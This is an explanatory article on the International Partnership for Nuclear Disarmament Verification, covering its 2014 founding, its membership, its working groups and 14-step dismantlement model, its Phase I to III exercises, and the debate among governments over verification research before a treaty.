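# The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification and Verification Research Before a Treaty

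## The partnership and the problem it was set up to study

The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV) is a group of about 30 states that studies how outsiders could check that a country has taken its nuclear warheads apart. The US State Department launched it in December 2014 with the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that works to prevent nuclear, biological and chemical attacks. Only a minority of members have nuclear weapons. The members' experts write papers, try out measuring equipment and rehearse inspections that no treaty yet provides for. This is pre-treaty research, meaning technical work on verification done before any agreement exists that would use it. The partnership has no right to inspect anything or to negotiate on anyone's behalf.

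### Proof without a look inside

Suppose a state announces that it has dismantled a hundred warheads. Other states want proof, and the obvious way to provide it would be to let their experts watch. The state will refuse, because its warhead designs are among its most closely guarded secrets and anyone who saw a warhead being dismantled would learn a good deal about how to make one.

The law also limits what inspectors may learn about a warhead. The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. Article I bars them from giving nuclear weapons to anyone or helping a state without such weapons to make them. Article II bars all other parties from accepting nuclear weapons and from seeking or receiving help in making them. If a Norwegian inspector left a British facility knowing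 the dimensions of a warhead's core, both governments could therefore be in breach. Yet Article VI obliges all parties to pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament, which gives the states without nuclear weapons a strong interest in knowing whether the others have disarmed.

The secrecy covers more than design drawings. According to IPNDV's *Phase I Summary Report* (2017), even the mass and centre of gravity of a warhead inside its closed container are likely to be classified. Inspectors of civilian nuclear material already have instruments that could measure much of what is in such a container, but without modification these would reveal classified information.

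Washington and Moscow never had to face this problem in their arms control treaties. Anita Friedt, then a senior official in the State Department's arms control bureau, traced the history for an audience in Vienna in *Disarmament Verification and the NPT Ahead* (2015). The earliest strategic treaty relied on satellite images and similar means. Later ones let inspectors onto bases, where they could eventually count the warheads deployed on missiles. But these treaties limited only missiles, bombers and deployed warheads. A warhead taken off its missile could go into a storage bunker, and neither side had to destroy it or show the other what became of it.

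Under New START, the last of these treaties, whose term ran to February 2026, inspectors sometimes checked individual objects. Friedt explained that they were confirming that an item on a missile was non-nuclear, as the other side had declared. Such a test reveals little, since the object is not a weapon. She expected treaties with lower limits to require proof instead that an object declared to be a warhead is one. The fewer warheads each side keeps, the more a few undeclared ones would matter.

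Four terms recur in nearly everything written on nuclear disarmament verification. *Authentication* means establishing that an object presented as a nuclear warhead or warhead component really is one; without it, the host (the state whose warheads are to be eliminated) could present a dummy and keep the real thing. An *information barrier* is a set of equipment and procedures for taking a sensitive measurement and showing the inspectors only a simple result, such as a green or red light. *Chain of custody* is the combination of seals, tags, surveillance and records that shows nobody swapped or opened an item between two checks. *Managed access* is a set of rules under which the host lets inspectors into a sensitive site but hides what they may not see. The two sides negotiate these rules (Horner and Davenport, 2016, *Verification Partnership Coalesces*), so the inspectors know beforehand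 what they will not be shown.

The partnership began with a scenario in which a warhead arrives at the dismantlement facility in a closed container. The inspectors tag and seal the container and measure it through an information barrier. The host's technicians then take it into a room that the inspectors have already searched, shut the door and dismantle the warhead. Afterwards, the inspectors measure the containers that come out, some holding nuclear material and some high explosive, and search the room again. Because only the host sees the dismantlement, which is the most important step, the partners accepted in their 2017 report that complete certainty is impossible and that confidence has to come from combining indirect observations. Both sides also have to trust the equipment, since the host needs to know that it leaks no secrets and the inspectors need to know that the host has not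 rigged it to show a green light.

Piet de Klerk, a Dutch ambassador who co-chaired one of the working groups, told Horner and Davenport that what a state can show outsiders under its classification rules was "the crux of the matter."

### The launch and the reasons for it

Governments had worked on the problem before. In the Trilateral Initiative, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear programmes, studied how to verify stored plutonium from US and Russian weapons. The UK-Norway Initiative, which began in 2007, was the first well-known case of a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them researching warhead dismantlement together. In one exercise they swapped roles, and Norway played the state with nuclear weapons.

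Accounts differ slightly on who had the idea for something larger. Frank Rose, the assistant secretary of state responsible for arms control, told Horner and Davenport that it came from an NTI study published in 2014. According to the partnership's own history, State Department officials were already considering an informal consortium of countries in the second half of 2013, when NTI was partway through its two-year study, and the two efforts developed independently before merging. They cannot have been very independent, because Corey Hinderstein (2024), in *Acting Principal Deputy Administrator Corey Hinderstein Remarks at the International Partnership*, recalled leading the NTI project with senior people from the US Departments of State, Defense and Energy and with the governments of Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom. More than 40 experts took part. Their reports, published in July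 2014 as *Innovating Verification*, recommended that states start working together to find and fill gaps in verification.

Rose Gottemoeller, the under secretary of state for arms control, announced the partnership in Prague on 4 December 2014. President Obama had given a speech there five years earlier committing the United States to seeking a world without nuclear weapons, and Gottemoeller (2014), in *The Vision of Prague Endures*, presented her visit as a continuation of that speech. The partners first met in Washington on 19 and 20 March 2015, where Frank Rose (2015) gave the opening remarks, *International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification Kickoff*.

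The official reasons were partly technical, including Friedt's point about positives and negatives and the shortage of people who knew the subject. In its launch announcement, NTI said that only a handful of countries, chiefly the United States and Russia, had deep experience of verifying nuclear disarmament, so most countries could not take a meaningful part in checking an agreement if one were reached. Friedt added that good ideas could also come from countries other than these two.

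The other reasons were diplomatic, and the officials were fairly open about them. The NPT's parties were about to hold their five-yearly review conference, and Friedt said that America's commitment to disarmament would be one of the country's key messages there. She explained the partnership's creation by saying, "There is no viable alternative to practical, verifiable step-by-step disarmament." By then, many governments were looking for an alternative to the step-by-step approach. Ortiz, in *International Partnership Updates on Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, described a series of conferences on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons, which began in Norway in March 2013 and reached Vienna in the same month as Gottemoeller's announcement. Hinderstein, then at NTI, told Morley (2015), in *State Dept., NTI Partner on Verification*, that the partnership's goals were education for states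 without nuclear weapons, technical progress, and support for "practical, realistic" approaches to disarmament. Colonel Marek Sobótka of Poland, another co-chair, expected the results to prove to the wider world how complex and difficult disarmament would be.

The technical purpose was not necessarily a pretext, since a government could evidently want faster disarmament and also want to know how to check it. Norway had started the humanitarian conferences, but it also hosted the partnership's second full meeting and contributed its experience of working with the British.

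### How it works

The State Department and NTI run the partnership jointly. A State Department official told Morley that the department had never before joined with an outside organisation to bring in expertise from states without nuclear weapons. Joan Rohlfing, NTI's president, called it a "Track 1.5" effort, diplomats' shorthand for a mix of official talks (Track 1) and talks among private experts (Track 2). NTI helped with recruiting and planning the agenda, built a public library of more than 200 documents on verification in the first year, and publishes the partnership's reports.

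Senior officials and technical experts meet in plenaries, at first about once a year, to review progress and decide what comes next. The research itself goes on in working groups, which any partner may join. At their Oslo meeting in November 2015 the partners settled the terms of reference for the first three, which CBRNE Central summarised from a State Department text. One group worked out what information inspectors would need at the dismantlement stage and by what criteria to judge it. Another looked for lessons in existing inspection regimes. The remaining group dealt with the technical side of authentication and chain of custody. Two countries chaired each group:

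| Working group, 2015 to 2017 | Co-chairs |
|---|---|
| Monitoring and verification objectives | The Netherlands and the United Kingdom (at first the Netherlands and Italy) |
| On-site inspections | Australia and Poland |
| Technical challenges and solutions | Sweden and the United States |

By 2017, every group had a chair or co-chair from a state without nuclear weapons, and two such states ran the inspections group without a nuclear power. The partners have since rearranged the groups more than once as the work moved through three phases. *International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024), a working paper by Switzerland and the United States for the NPT's parties, gives the end of 2025 as the end of the third phase and early 2026 as the target for starting a fourth.

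All the work is unclassified, which was a condition of including so many countries. The partners can therefore publish their main documents, but a British or American weapons scientist in a working group may be unable to answer a colleague's question despite knowing the answer.

Nothing the partnership produces is binding. According to a disclaimer at the front of the 2017 report, its views are those of the experts who wrote it and do not bind any government, legally or politically, in any discussion of present or future agreements. A commentary for the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, noted that the partnership also serves no specific arms control agreement, current or future. Hinderstein, who by 2024 was a senior official at the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of American warheads, considered this informality a strength because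 government experts could talk frankly, without prepared statements. However, governments remain free to ignore a finding even when their experts generally agree on it.

### Who pays and who belongs

The partnership's 2017 report, the 2024 working paper and NTI's announcements give no budget, so it is only partly clear who pays. Participation and contributions are voluntary. Hinderstein said that the NNSA had supported the work since its inception, and Gottemoeller said at the launch that NTI would bring resources as well as ideas. Canada also gave NTI money for the project. Rohlfing thanked the Canadian government in the foreword to Dunn (2017), in *Walkthrough Exercise Summary*, but did not name the sum. Governments take turns hosting meetings. Norway, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Argentina each held a plenary in the first three years, and the United States hosted two working-group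 meetings in Geneva. The largest cost is probably the time of government scientists and diplomats, whom their ministries and laboratories would be paying anyway, so even a published budget would probably understate what the research costs.

Membership is easier to establish, although the published figures disagree, largely because people count members differently. The best dated count is in the working paper that Switzerland and the United States submitted on 28 May 2024, which names 30 countries, including the Holy See, plus the European Union. A year earlier, Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2023(11) Nuclear Disarmament Verifications* (2023) had put the figure at 28 countries together with the EU and the Vatican.

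| Date | Count | Who is in it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | 26 states and the EU | All who had attended some activity, with the Holy See, China and Russia | Horner and Davenport |
| November 2017 | 29 states and the EU | The same basis, with China and Russia marked as observers | IPNDV |
| 2023 | 28 states, the EU and the Holy See | The Holy See listed separately | Hiroshima for Global Peace |
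| May 2024 | 30 states and the EU | Named partners, with the Holy See but without China and Russia | Switzerland and the United States |

Counting the Holy See as a state raises the 2023 total from 28 to 29, which differs by one from the number of countries on the 2024 list. The 2024 list no longer includes the two observers from the 2017 list, and it adds Hungary, Nigeria and Romania.

Not all the listed partners attend regularly. According to NTI's *IPNDV Phase II Concludes in Ottawa*, 24 countries and the EU sent people to the December 2019 meeting in Ottawa that closed the second phase. An online event at the end of 2021, during the pandemic, drew 11 partner countries, and the tenth-anniversary meeting in Geneva in June 2024 drew experts from 20.

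Frank Rose told Horner and Davenport that the organisers had first approached countries with an interest in verification and some technical expertise, and that some had declined. South Africa would have been an obvious partner, since it built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. A State Department spokesman said in 2016 that it would be "a valued addition", but South Africa is not on the 2024 list. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea are not on it either. Russia and China took part only in the first phase, as observers. The United States, the United Kingdom and France are the only members among the nine states that have nuclear weapons.

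## What the working groups produced, 2015 to 2025

The partnership mainly produced papers on how inspectors could track a warhead as it is taken out of service. From 2015 to 2017, its experts focused on dismantlement. In 2018 and 2019, they extended the work to the stages before and after dismantlement, and from 2020 to 2025 they applied the results to an imaginary country with 500 warheads.

### Phase I and the 14-step model

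The group on monitoring and verification objectives began by considering the whole life of a nuclear weapon. IPNDV reported in 2017 that the group had concluded that dismantling weapons would lead to disarmament only if someone could guarantee that the state was making no new material for weapons. The group also drafted seven principles for verification, some of which conflict. For example, inspectors must gather enough evidence to give the other parties confidence without learning anything that would help anyone build a weapon, and the effort must be worth its cost.

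The inspections group worked on inspection rules for a treaty with many parties, whereas most earlier research had assumed an agreement between two countries. Such rules have to apply consistently to every party, although no two dismantlement plants are alike. The group therefore proposed a common protocol for all inspections and a separate agreement for each facility setting out managed access there. An executive body of the treaty would approve how each facility agreement put the protocol into practice.

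The technology group sorted the available instruments by task and listed what was still missing. Together the three groups wrote more than 50 working papers.

The partners divided up the problem with the 14-step model, a generic description of a warhead's path from deployment to the disposition of its material (final disposal or conversion to another use). They assumed that the host would make a declaration at every step.

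1. The host removes the warhead from its missile or other delivery system at the deployment site.
2. The warhead goes into storage at that site.
3. The host transports it to long-term storage.
4. It waits there for dismantlement.
5. The host transports it to the dismantlement facility.
6. It goes into storage at the facility.
7. The host moves it within the facility to the dismantlement area.
8. Technicians dismantle it.
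9. The host moves the separate components within the facility.
10. The components go into storage at the facility.
11. The host transports them to other facilities.
12. They stay in monitored storage.
13. The host moves them to disposition facilities.
14. The components undergo disposition.

The partners started with the middle steps, 6 to 10, because the need for proof and the need for secrecy conflict most directly during dismantlement. But inspectors cannot learn from these five steps whether the state has declared all its warheads, and the steps end with plutonium in a storeroom, from which the state might take it back.

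### One warhead, step by step

On 27 June 2017, members of the three groups held a one-day walkthrough of steps 6 to 10 to see whether their separate results fitted together. Dunn, a former US arms control official who took part, wrote the summary. Participants were to assume that an international team was monitoring the first of many dismantlements, at 14 working days per warhead, that the host was cooperating fully, and that both sides already trusted the inspection equipment.

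The exercise left out steps 1 to 5, but one participant pointed out that they matter because inspectors who first see a warhead at the dismantlement facility have little evidence that it was ever on a missile. Inspectors could instead attach tags and seals when the host puts the warhead into its container at the base, and check them after each move and each period of storage. A broken seal would mean that someone could have swapped the warhead on the way.

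At step 6 the container arrives at the facility. Inspectors attach a unique identifier and seals, unless they did so earlier, and compare the container with the host's records. Suitable seals exist, but an electronic one might send energy into the warhead, and no seal may delay a crew that has to open the container in an emergency. The inspectors also have to make sure that nobody can take the container out of the storage room unnoticed, which participants expected to be harder than sealing it. They can compare the room with its design drawings and watch the exits and outer walls, but they may not examine the inner walls because that could reveal classified information.

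A seal shows only that nobody has opened the container since the inspectors closed it, so the inspectors also have to measure the contents in case there is a dummy inside. To pass in the exercise, a container had to hold more than 500 grams of plutonium or uranium with enough of the isotopes useful for weapons (over 90% plutonium-239 or over 20% uranium-235). It also had to hold more than a minimum quantity of the high explosive that sets off the nuclear material. Dunn gives this quantity as "X" because the partners had not settled on a figure.

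Plutonium was easier to detect than uranium or explosives because inspectors can pick up the radiation it gives off. To detect uranium, they might have to send neutrons into the container, which raises safety concerns, and one technical adviser was unsure whether this would ever be possible. For explosives, the available methods might show only that the container could hold some. Several participants thought it mattered more to establish that the nuclear material was there and that the host had separated it from the rest. Most still wanted to check for explosives because even a weak result adds some confidence.

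Many participants were interested in templates. A template is a set of measurements of a warhead, kept behind an information barrier, that inspectors can compare with later measurements. Templates could help inspectors detect a decoy or recover after a failure in the chain of custody. However, the detectors would have to be in exactly the same position every time, and warheads made from the same batch of material might be hard to tell apart.

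At step 7 the host moves the container to the dismantlement area. The inspectors do not watch, partly for security and partly because the size and proportions of even a closed container could reveal something about the weapon. If someone swaps the container on the way, the inspectors have to discover it from the seals and identifier when it arrives.

Before the warhead enters the dismantlement area at step 8, inspectors search the area for nuclear material and explosives and install detectors at its entrance. The area may be full of shrouded equipment, since the host may also use the facility to refurbish the warheads it is keeping. When somebody asked why the host could not set aside a facility for dismantlement alone, a participant from a nuclear-armed state objected to the cost, among other things. But at 14 working days per warhead, a facility would get through only about 20 a year, so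 large reductions might keep a dedicated facility fully occupied.

The host then takes the warhead apart out of the inspectors' sight. Some of the plutonium could stay hidden in the area or leave in the wrong container. Besides the nuclear material and explosives, the host has to bring out electronics, tools and the container the warhead arrived in. Inspectors could check each of these, but several participants proposed searching the area again instead, after the declared material had left and before anything else did.

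In Step 9, the separated parts go to storage under new seals. During the exercise, inspectors also measured the parts at this step. Uranium isotopes are easier to measure once the uranium is out of the weapon. If the explosive was still hard to identify, the host could burn it while the inspectors watched. A template would help here too, because matching measurements from before and after dismantlement would connect the material to the original warhead.

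Participants thought step 10, temporary storage, would be very manageable with seals, surveillance and occasional new measurements. Steps 11 to 14, which again lay outside the exercise, repeat the pattern of transport and storage until disposition, when inspectors need to confirm that the host is disposing of the material it took from its warheads. A failure this late would undo much of the earlier work, since the plutonium could go into new warheads.

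The participants agreed on a conclusion that became the partnership's key judgment for Phase I. They said that tough challenges remained, but that the technologies, information barriers and procedures they had identified "should make possible" warhead dismantlement under multilateral monitoring without endangering safety, security or secrets.

This conclusion was reasonable if it meant that the experts had found no step where monitoring was plainly impossible, but it was weak evidence that monitoring would detect cheating. The organisers had assumed that the host was honest and the equipment trustworthy, and doubts about both are much of the reason for having inspectors. One technology adviser also told the participants that nobody had yet tested an information barrier on a mock-up of a nuclear weapon.

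### Phase II, from one warhead to an arsenal

The partners began 2018 with three new working groups. Poland and the United Kingdom led the one on declarations, Australia and the Netherlands led the one on reductions, and Sweden and the United States led the one on technologies.

The declarations group studied how to check a state's claim about its total number of warheads, a problem Phase I had left open. Inspectors have to confirm the number at declared sites, and they also need evidence that no nuclear weapon or weapon material is present elsewhere, which is called verification of absence. According to IPNDV's *Phase II Summary Report* (2019), the group examined how warhead counting might be based on the rules of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, a 1990 agreement that limited tanks, artillery and aircraft. Those rules are probably more useful for keeping track of declared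 warheads than for searching for undeclared ones, because a warhead is easier to hide than a tank and inspectors are not allowed to look at it closely.

The reductions group described the inspections needed at each of the 14 steps, including the nine outside the basic dismantlement scenario. It also compared the options for disposition, which Phase I had barely covered.

The technology group had inherited a list of gaps from its predecessor. In 2017, the partners had no satisfactory way to do the following:

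- detect explosives in a closed container without taking a swipe sample or damaging the container or its contents
- establish that the amount of explosive exceeded a set minimum when the container might also hold other things
- measure uranium's isotopes and minimum mass from its own radiation alone

Other tools existed in some form but needed more development. These included templates, methods for detecting explosives in a room from a distance, and information barriers that would work with several kinds of instrument.

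Two years later, much of the list remained. At a one-day tabletop exercise in Utrecht in June 2019, more than 40 participants named four priorities for development: templates, information barriers, the detection of highly enriched uranium, and ways to measure the absence of nuclear material. Explosives were not among the four, although IPNDV did not report that anyone had solved the problem. The same month, in one of the phase's technology demonstrations, Dutch scientists had shown partners several detection methods that might help.

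The Utrecht exercise began with a state that had declared all its warheads and agreed to dismantle some of them. It ended with a short game in which teams of hosts and inspectors had to plan the dismantlement of hundreds of warheads in five years. They also discussed what inspectors should do if the host refused them access. At the walkthrough's rate of about 20 warheads a year, a single facility would finish only 100 in five years, so inspectors might have to cover several facilities at once and decide which warheads to measure.

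The participants found that verification requires choices of this kind, including whether and when to measure radiation. But they could not tell which choice was best without knowing what the treaty required and what the inspected state's nuclear complex looked like, so they asked for a detailed fictional state in the next phase.

IPNDV concluded that the 2019 exercises and demonstrations had shown that multilateral verification of dismantlement was possible, though challenging. This was firmer than the earlier "should make possible", but the technical case had not advanced as far as the wording. The partners still listed information barriers and uranium detection as priority problems, and the walkthrough participants had considered an information barrier essential for measuring a warhead's nuclear material.

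### Phase III and the state of Ipindovia

According to NTI (2020), Phase III was due to begin in March 2020, the month the World Health Organization declared Covid-19 a pandemic. The partners moved at least some of their meetings online, including the event at the end of 2021. They planned a full case study of a fictional nuclear-armed "Country X", according to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *(10) Verifications of Nuclear Weapons Reductions*.

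At first they split into two task groups, one of which approached inspections from the host's side and the other from the inspectors'. A third group, the Technology Track, studied the equipment for both. Switzerland and the United States explained that the partners reorganised after two years so that they could study operational questions in more detail. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(11) Nuclear Disarmament Verifications* (2024) dates the change to a plenary in December 2022, which set up four groups:

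| Group | Task |
|---|---|
| Limitations | How to verify that a state keeps no more than 500 warheads |
| Reductions | How to verify that the same state goes from 500 warheads to zero |
| Concepts | Questions common to both cases, such as how much confidence different measures provide |
| Technology Track | Equipment for the other three groups |

The state is called Ipindovia, presumably after the partnership's initials. It belongs to an agreement with several other countries. The partnership treats the limit of 500 and the reduction to zero as two different agreements that the same country might have joined, not as successive stages of one treaty.

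A state that wanted to cheat would probably do so differently under the two agreements. If it has promised to give up all its warheads, it can present fakes for dismantlement and keep the real ones. Under a limit, it may keep 500 warheads anyway, so it has less reason to present fakes and would do better to leave any extra warheads out of its declaration.

A worked example shows how differently inspectors would fare against these two kinds of cheating. The author devised the example and all its numbers except the 500 warheads, which come from the partnership. Suppose Ipindovia presents 500 containers for dismantlement, but 10 of them hold fakes because the government has kept 10 real warheads. Inspectors choose n containers at random and authenticate the contents with a test that never mistakes a fake for a warhead or vice versa.

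The chance that the first container holds a real warhead is 490/500. If it does, 489 of the remaining 499 are also real, so the chance for the second is 489/499, and so on. Multiplying these fractions gives the chance that the inspectors draw only real warheads. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance that they pick at least one fake:

P = 1 − [490/500 × 489/499 × … × (491 − n)/(501 − n)]

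P is 89.8% with 101 containers and just over 90% with 102. Inspectors would therefore have to authenticate 102 warheads, about a fifth of the total, for a 90% chance of catching the fraud. Finding one fake is enough to show that the host has cheated. Smaller frauds require many more checks, and if only one container held a fake, inspectors would need to test 450. If the test recognised only 80% of fakes, the chance of catching the original fraud with 102 checks would fall to about 83%.

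Now suppose that Ipindovia declares 490 warheads and hides the other 10 in a disused mine. Every declared container holds a real warhead, so inspectors could authenticate all 490 and find nothing wrong. A larger sample or a better detector would make no difference, because the hidden warheads are not on the list from which inspectors draw their sample. To find them, inspectors need other evidence, such as searches of undeclared places or old production records that do not match the declared total.

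This is one reason the partners describe confidence as accumulating over many checks. In the same fictional example, if inspectors drew a second, independent sample of 102 from the 500 containers, their chance of missing all 10 fakes would fall from about 10% to 1%. If they instead compared the containers with the host's records, and this had an even chance of exposing the fraud whatever the measurements showed, the chance of missing it would fall to 5%.

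The calculation depends on the checks failing independently. A dummy good enough to fool a detector will probably fool it again next year, so repeating a measurement may add much less than calculated. Adding a different kind of check, such as a review of records, is safer because the host would then have to fool the inspectors with both the dummy and forged records. Participants in the 2017 walkthrough similarly described monitoring as a system in which one technique makes up for the limits of another.

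No method exists for adding up the confidence that real checks provide. Nobody knows the chance that a seal will fail to show tampering, or that an inspector will overlook a forged record, as precisely as the example requires. Dunn reports that no walkthrough participants would estimate how much confidence the whole process could provide, or how much governments would need. In 2024, according to Switzerland and the United States, the Concepts group was still assessing how alternative measures affect confidence. Many checks together are better than one, but that does not establish whether they are enough.

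### The Oslo meeting and a possible fourth phase

The partners marked their tenth anniversary in 2024 with a report on the decade's work. In a working paper that year, Switzerland and the United States gave a new key judgment, that the partnership had identified a "substantial toolkit" for verifying reductions, dismantlement and limits. This claim is more cautious than the one made in 2019, and the record supports it better, since a toolkit can be substantial even if some of its tools do not work yet. The European Leadership Network's *10 at 10* (2024) still listed verification of absence and of disposition, two problems that go back to Phase I, among the subjects for further work.

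The partners held a working meeting in Oslo from 2 to 6 June 2025. The Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026* (2026) says they refined papers on confidence in verification, on irreversibility (how to make it hard for a state to rebuild its arsenal) and on the elements of a verification strategy. They also identified possible subjects for later work, including an exercise in verifying the transport of warheads, which the 2017 walkthrough had left out. Another was greater use of national technical means, such as a country's own satellites, which might help with places that inspectors never visit. They also suggested applying emerging technologies.

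The partners had hoped to start a fourth phase in early 2026, but it is unclear whether they have agreed on one. In March 2026, the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace published an account of the Oslo meeting that includes the ideas for later work but no decision to begin another phase.

The UN General Assembly has created a group with an agenda similar to the partnership's. In December 2025 it adopted a proposal by Brazil and Norway for 21 technical experts to study disarmament verification in four two-week sessions between January 2027 and September 2029. Their programme runs from declarations and the removal of deployed warheads to dismantlement and the handling of nuclear material. According to the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace, 170 countries voted in favour and only Russia and the United States voted against. The American vote makes US support for a fourth phase of the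 partnership less certain, though it does not show that Washington has given up on the partnership.

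## Three views of what verification research without a treaty is worth

In December 2024, the UN General Assembly asked governments for their views on setting up the expert group, which it created a year later. Their written replies explain why they do or do not want to work on verification before there is a treaty to verify. The British and EU replies name the partnership. Most of the arguments in the Russian, Chinese, Egyptian and Cuban replies apply equally to the partnership, although they do not name it.

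The British government, like most of the people who built the partnership, thinks that doing research now makes a later treaty possible. Egypt, Cuba, China and Russia, for different reasons, doubt that such work is worth much without binding obligations or at least a negotiation, and some of them suspect that it takes the place of disarmament. India and several specialists accept the need for research but want a different forum or simpler methods. These groups overlap, and China belongs partly to two of them.

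### Tools before a treaty

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary and vice chairman of NTI, made the case for early research at the partnership's first meeting in March 2015. NTI's *Des Browne Addresses New International Verification Partnership* quotes him complaining that "we have talked about multilateral disarmament without developing the tools" to achieve it. The American officials who founded the partnership reasoned similarly because they expected future treaties to cover warheads themselves.

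The United Kingdom argued in its 2025 reply that states will give up nuclear weapons only if they are highly confident that others are doing the same, and that verification is the established way to gain that confidence. It also argued that because the tools take time to develop, work on them has to start well before negotiators need them.

If verification is not ready, negotiators may have to settle for a narrower treaty. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union first discussed banning all nuclear tests but could not agree on the number of on-site inspections. Their 1963 treaty therefore left out underground tests and covered only tests each side could detect by its own means. Better instruments might have helped, since the number of inspections depended partly on how well seismologists could tell a test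 from an earthquake. But better instruments could not have changed how many foreign inspectors Moscow would tolerate, which also affected the number.

The claim that tools take years to develop is well supported. British scientists have worked on verification for more than 25 years, and their government still sees potential gaps in the technology. Most of the gaps the partners listed in 2017 were still open two years later.

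However, the British reply also concedes that "if there is political will, a technical solution can be found." More research beforehand would make that solution easier and more effective. This is a weaker claim for research than Browne's, which implied that governments could not disarm without the tools. On the British account, governments that wanted to disarm could develop what they needed, though later and probably at greater cost. The value of earlier research would then depend on how likely a treaty is.

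The same camp worries about negotiators' expertise as well as equipment. The last US-Russian arms control treaty has expired without a replacement, and Mayhew and colleagues warn that when talks resume, negotiators may know less than their predecessors. Their project brought together 25 diplomats, military experts and policymakers for three days of simulated negotiations over how to verify warheads. One co-author, Michael Edinger, had worked on the partnership at the State Department.

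States without nuclear weapons need experts too, because a government that does not understand a verification measure has little reason to trust its results. The United Kingdom therefore wants these states to help develop the measures. Argentina, which joined the partnership in 2016, also saw a diplomatic benefit, arguing in its reply to the United Nations (2017) that focusing on technical questions lays the groundwork for later political understandings.

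Irmgard Niemeyer brought many of these arguments together in ten lessons for the European Leadership Network in 2024. She heads the nuclear safeguards division at Forschungszentrum Jülich, the German research centre that hosted two of the exercises she cites. She writes that the partners kept talking while relations between the nuclear powers worsened, and that they assembled more technical experts and officials from states with and without nuclear weapons than any other initiative had. She also thinks every state can contribute something.

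She also considers multilateral verification possible, citing the partnership's key judgments. She thinks the partnership's concepts can guide negotiators and its toolkit can give them options. She wants more outreach and technical work, and argues that progress on verification strengthens the NPT.

To show the partnership's influence, Niemeyer says that its work informed a 2023 experiment at Menzingen in Switzerland and the discussions of a UN expert group. So other people working on verification have found the results useful. It is harder to know whether treaty negotiators would, since nobody has negotiated a treaty of this kind. In her last lesson, Niemeyer writes that advances in verification can lead to a world without nuclear weapons "alongside political will," so she does not claim that research is enough by itself.

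### Obligations before research

Many non-aligned states start from an inequality in the NPT. The treaty obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections of their civilian nuclear activities but places no such duty on the five nuclear-weapon states. The Group of Non-Aligned States Parties to the NPT, in *Verification* (2025), called on the five to accept full-scope inspections as well, partly to provide baseline data on disarmament. The group also wants them to do the following:

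- declare all their weapons-grade material to the IAEA and place it under international supervision as soon as practicable
- accept legally binding arrangements, within the IAEA, for verifying that they have removed material from weapons for good
- let a standing committee monitor and verify any reductions they make, whether alone or under bilateral agreements

For these states, the main thing missing is a legal duty to admit inspectors, which voluntary studies cannot create. They also have reason to be impatient. The Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace quotes South Africa as complaining in 2025 that little had come of promises made in 2000 and 2010 to develop such arrangements with the IAEA. South Africa added that some nuclear-weapon states had withdrawn material from safeguards.

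Supporters of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, the 2017 agreement usually called the ban treaty, also put the obligation to disarm before the details of inspection. Under Article 4, a nuclear-armed state can join while it still has its weapons. It must then give the other parties a legally binding plan, with deadlines, for eliminating its weapons under verification.

A defender of early research would reply that the nuclear-armed states will not make that promise until they know how verification would work. The German diplomat Michael Biontino argues similarly in the European Leadership Network's *The politics of nuclear disarmament verification* (2024) that states that rely on nuclear weapons for their security will keep disarming only if others verifiably and irreversibly meet their obligations. That is plausible, but it does not show that the research has to come first,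 because a government could commit itself in principle and then work out the inspections, as the ban treaty provides.

Egypt told the UN in 2025 that the world already has all the conceptual, technical and scientific means to verify disarmament, and that the nuclear-weapon states lack only the political will. Its view differs from the British worry about gaps because the two governments have different tasks in mind. Egypt wants inspectors to establish that a state has no nuclear weapons by checking its declarations of nuclear material, as the IAEA already does in many countries. The United Kingdom also wants to check the storage and dismantlement of individual warheads while a state still has an arsenal, and most of the unsolved measurement problems arise there.

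Some governments that support the ban treaty also support the partnership's work. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand belong to the treaty and to the Vienna Group of Ten, which in *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024) welcomed the partnership's efforts to develop credible measures and build global capacity. Mexico and Kazakhstan belong to both the treaty and the partnership. These governments evidently think they can demand disarmament and study how to verify it at the same time.

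### Does research take the place of disarmament?

Critics sometimes make the more serious charge that nuclear-weapon states use talk about verification to put off disarmament. Egypt warned in its written reply against attempts to "abuse" the widening discussion in this way. It repeated the warning at the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), where its delegate said such talks could distract from the essential issues or give nuclear-weapon states another pretext for delay. Egypt nevertheless voted for the new UN expert group. Cuba thought a group of experts could be useful and listed the specialists it should include, but insisted that creating one could not be a substitute or prerequisite for disarmament.

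Verification research could be a distraction even if every government meant well, because diplomats might spend too much of their limited time on it. It is a pretext only if a government does not want to disarm and finds it convenient to say that the tools are not ready.

On the second problem, the British government's reply insists that nobody may treat missing tools as "an excuse for not progressing disarmament." The General Assembly's 2024 resolution likewise described work on verification as neither a precondition nor a substitute for disarmament. Critics can quote such statements if a government later tries the excuse, but the statements do not prevent it from trying, because a government that wanted to delay could sign them without giving anything up.

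Biontino's defence is less reassuring on this point, because he calls effective verification a "necessary prerequisite" for eventual progress. If it is, a government could conclude that it should wait until the tools are finished, which is what Egypt fears. The British position is that governments with the will to disarm can find the tools. This is a better answer to the charge of delay, but a weaker argument for doing the research now.

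The partnership's founders may have had mixed motives, since they openly hoped to strengthen the case for step-by-step disarmament when many governments were losing patience with it. But to show that research replaced disarmament, critics would have to identify a reduction that a government postponed, or a negotiation it refused, because of the research. Egypt and Cuba cite no such case in their replies.

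According to the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace, the United States dismantled 1,837 warheads from 2015 to 2023 without any treaty requiring it to. The yearly number fell from 354 in 2017 to 69 in 2023, with about 2,000 retired warheads still waiting to be dismantled. The decline coincided with the partnership's work, but nothing suggests that the partnership caused it. The figures support Egypt's point that a willing state can dismantle warheads before the experts finish their research, but they don't show whether it can prove to outsiders that it has done so.

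### Negotiations before tools

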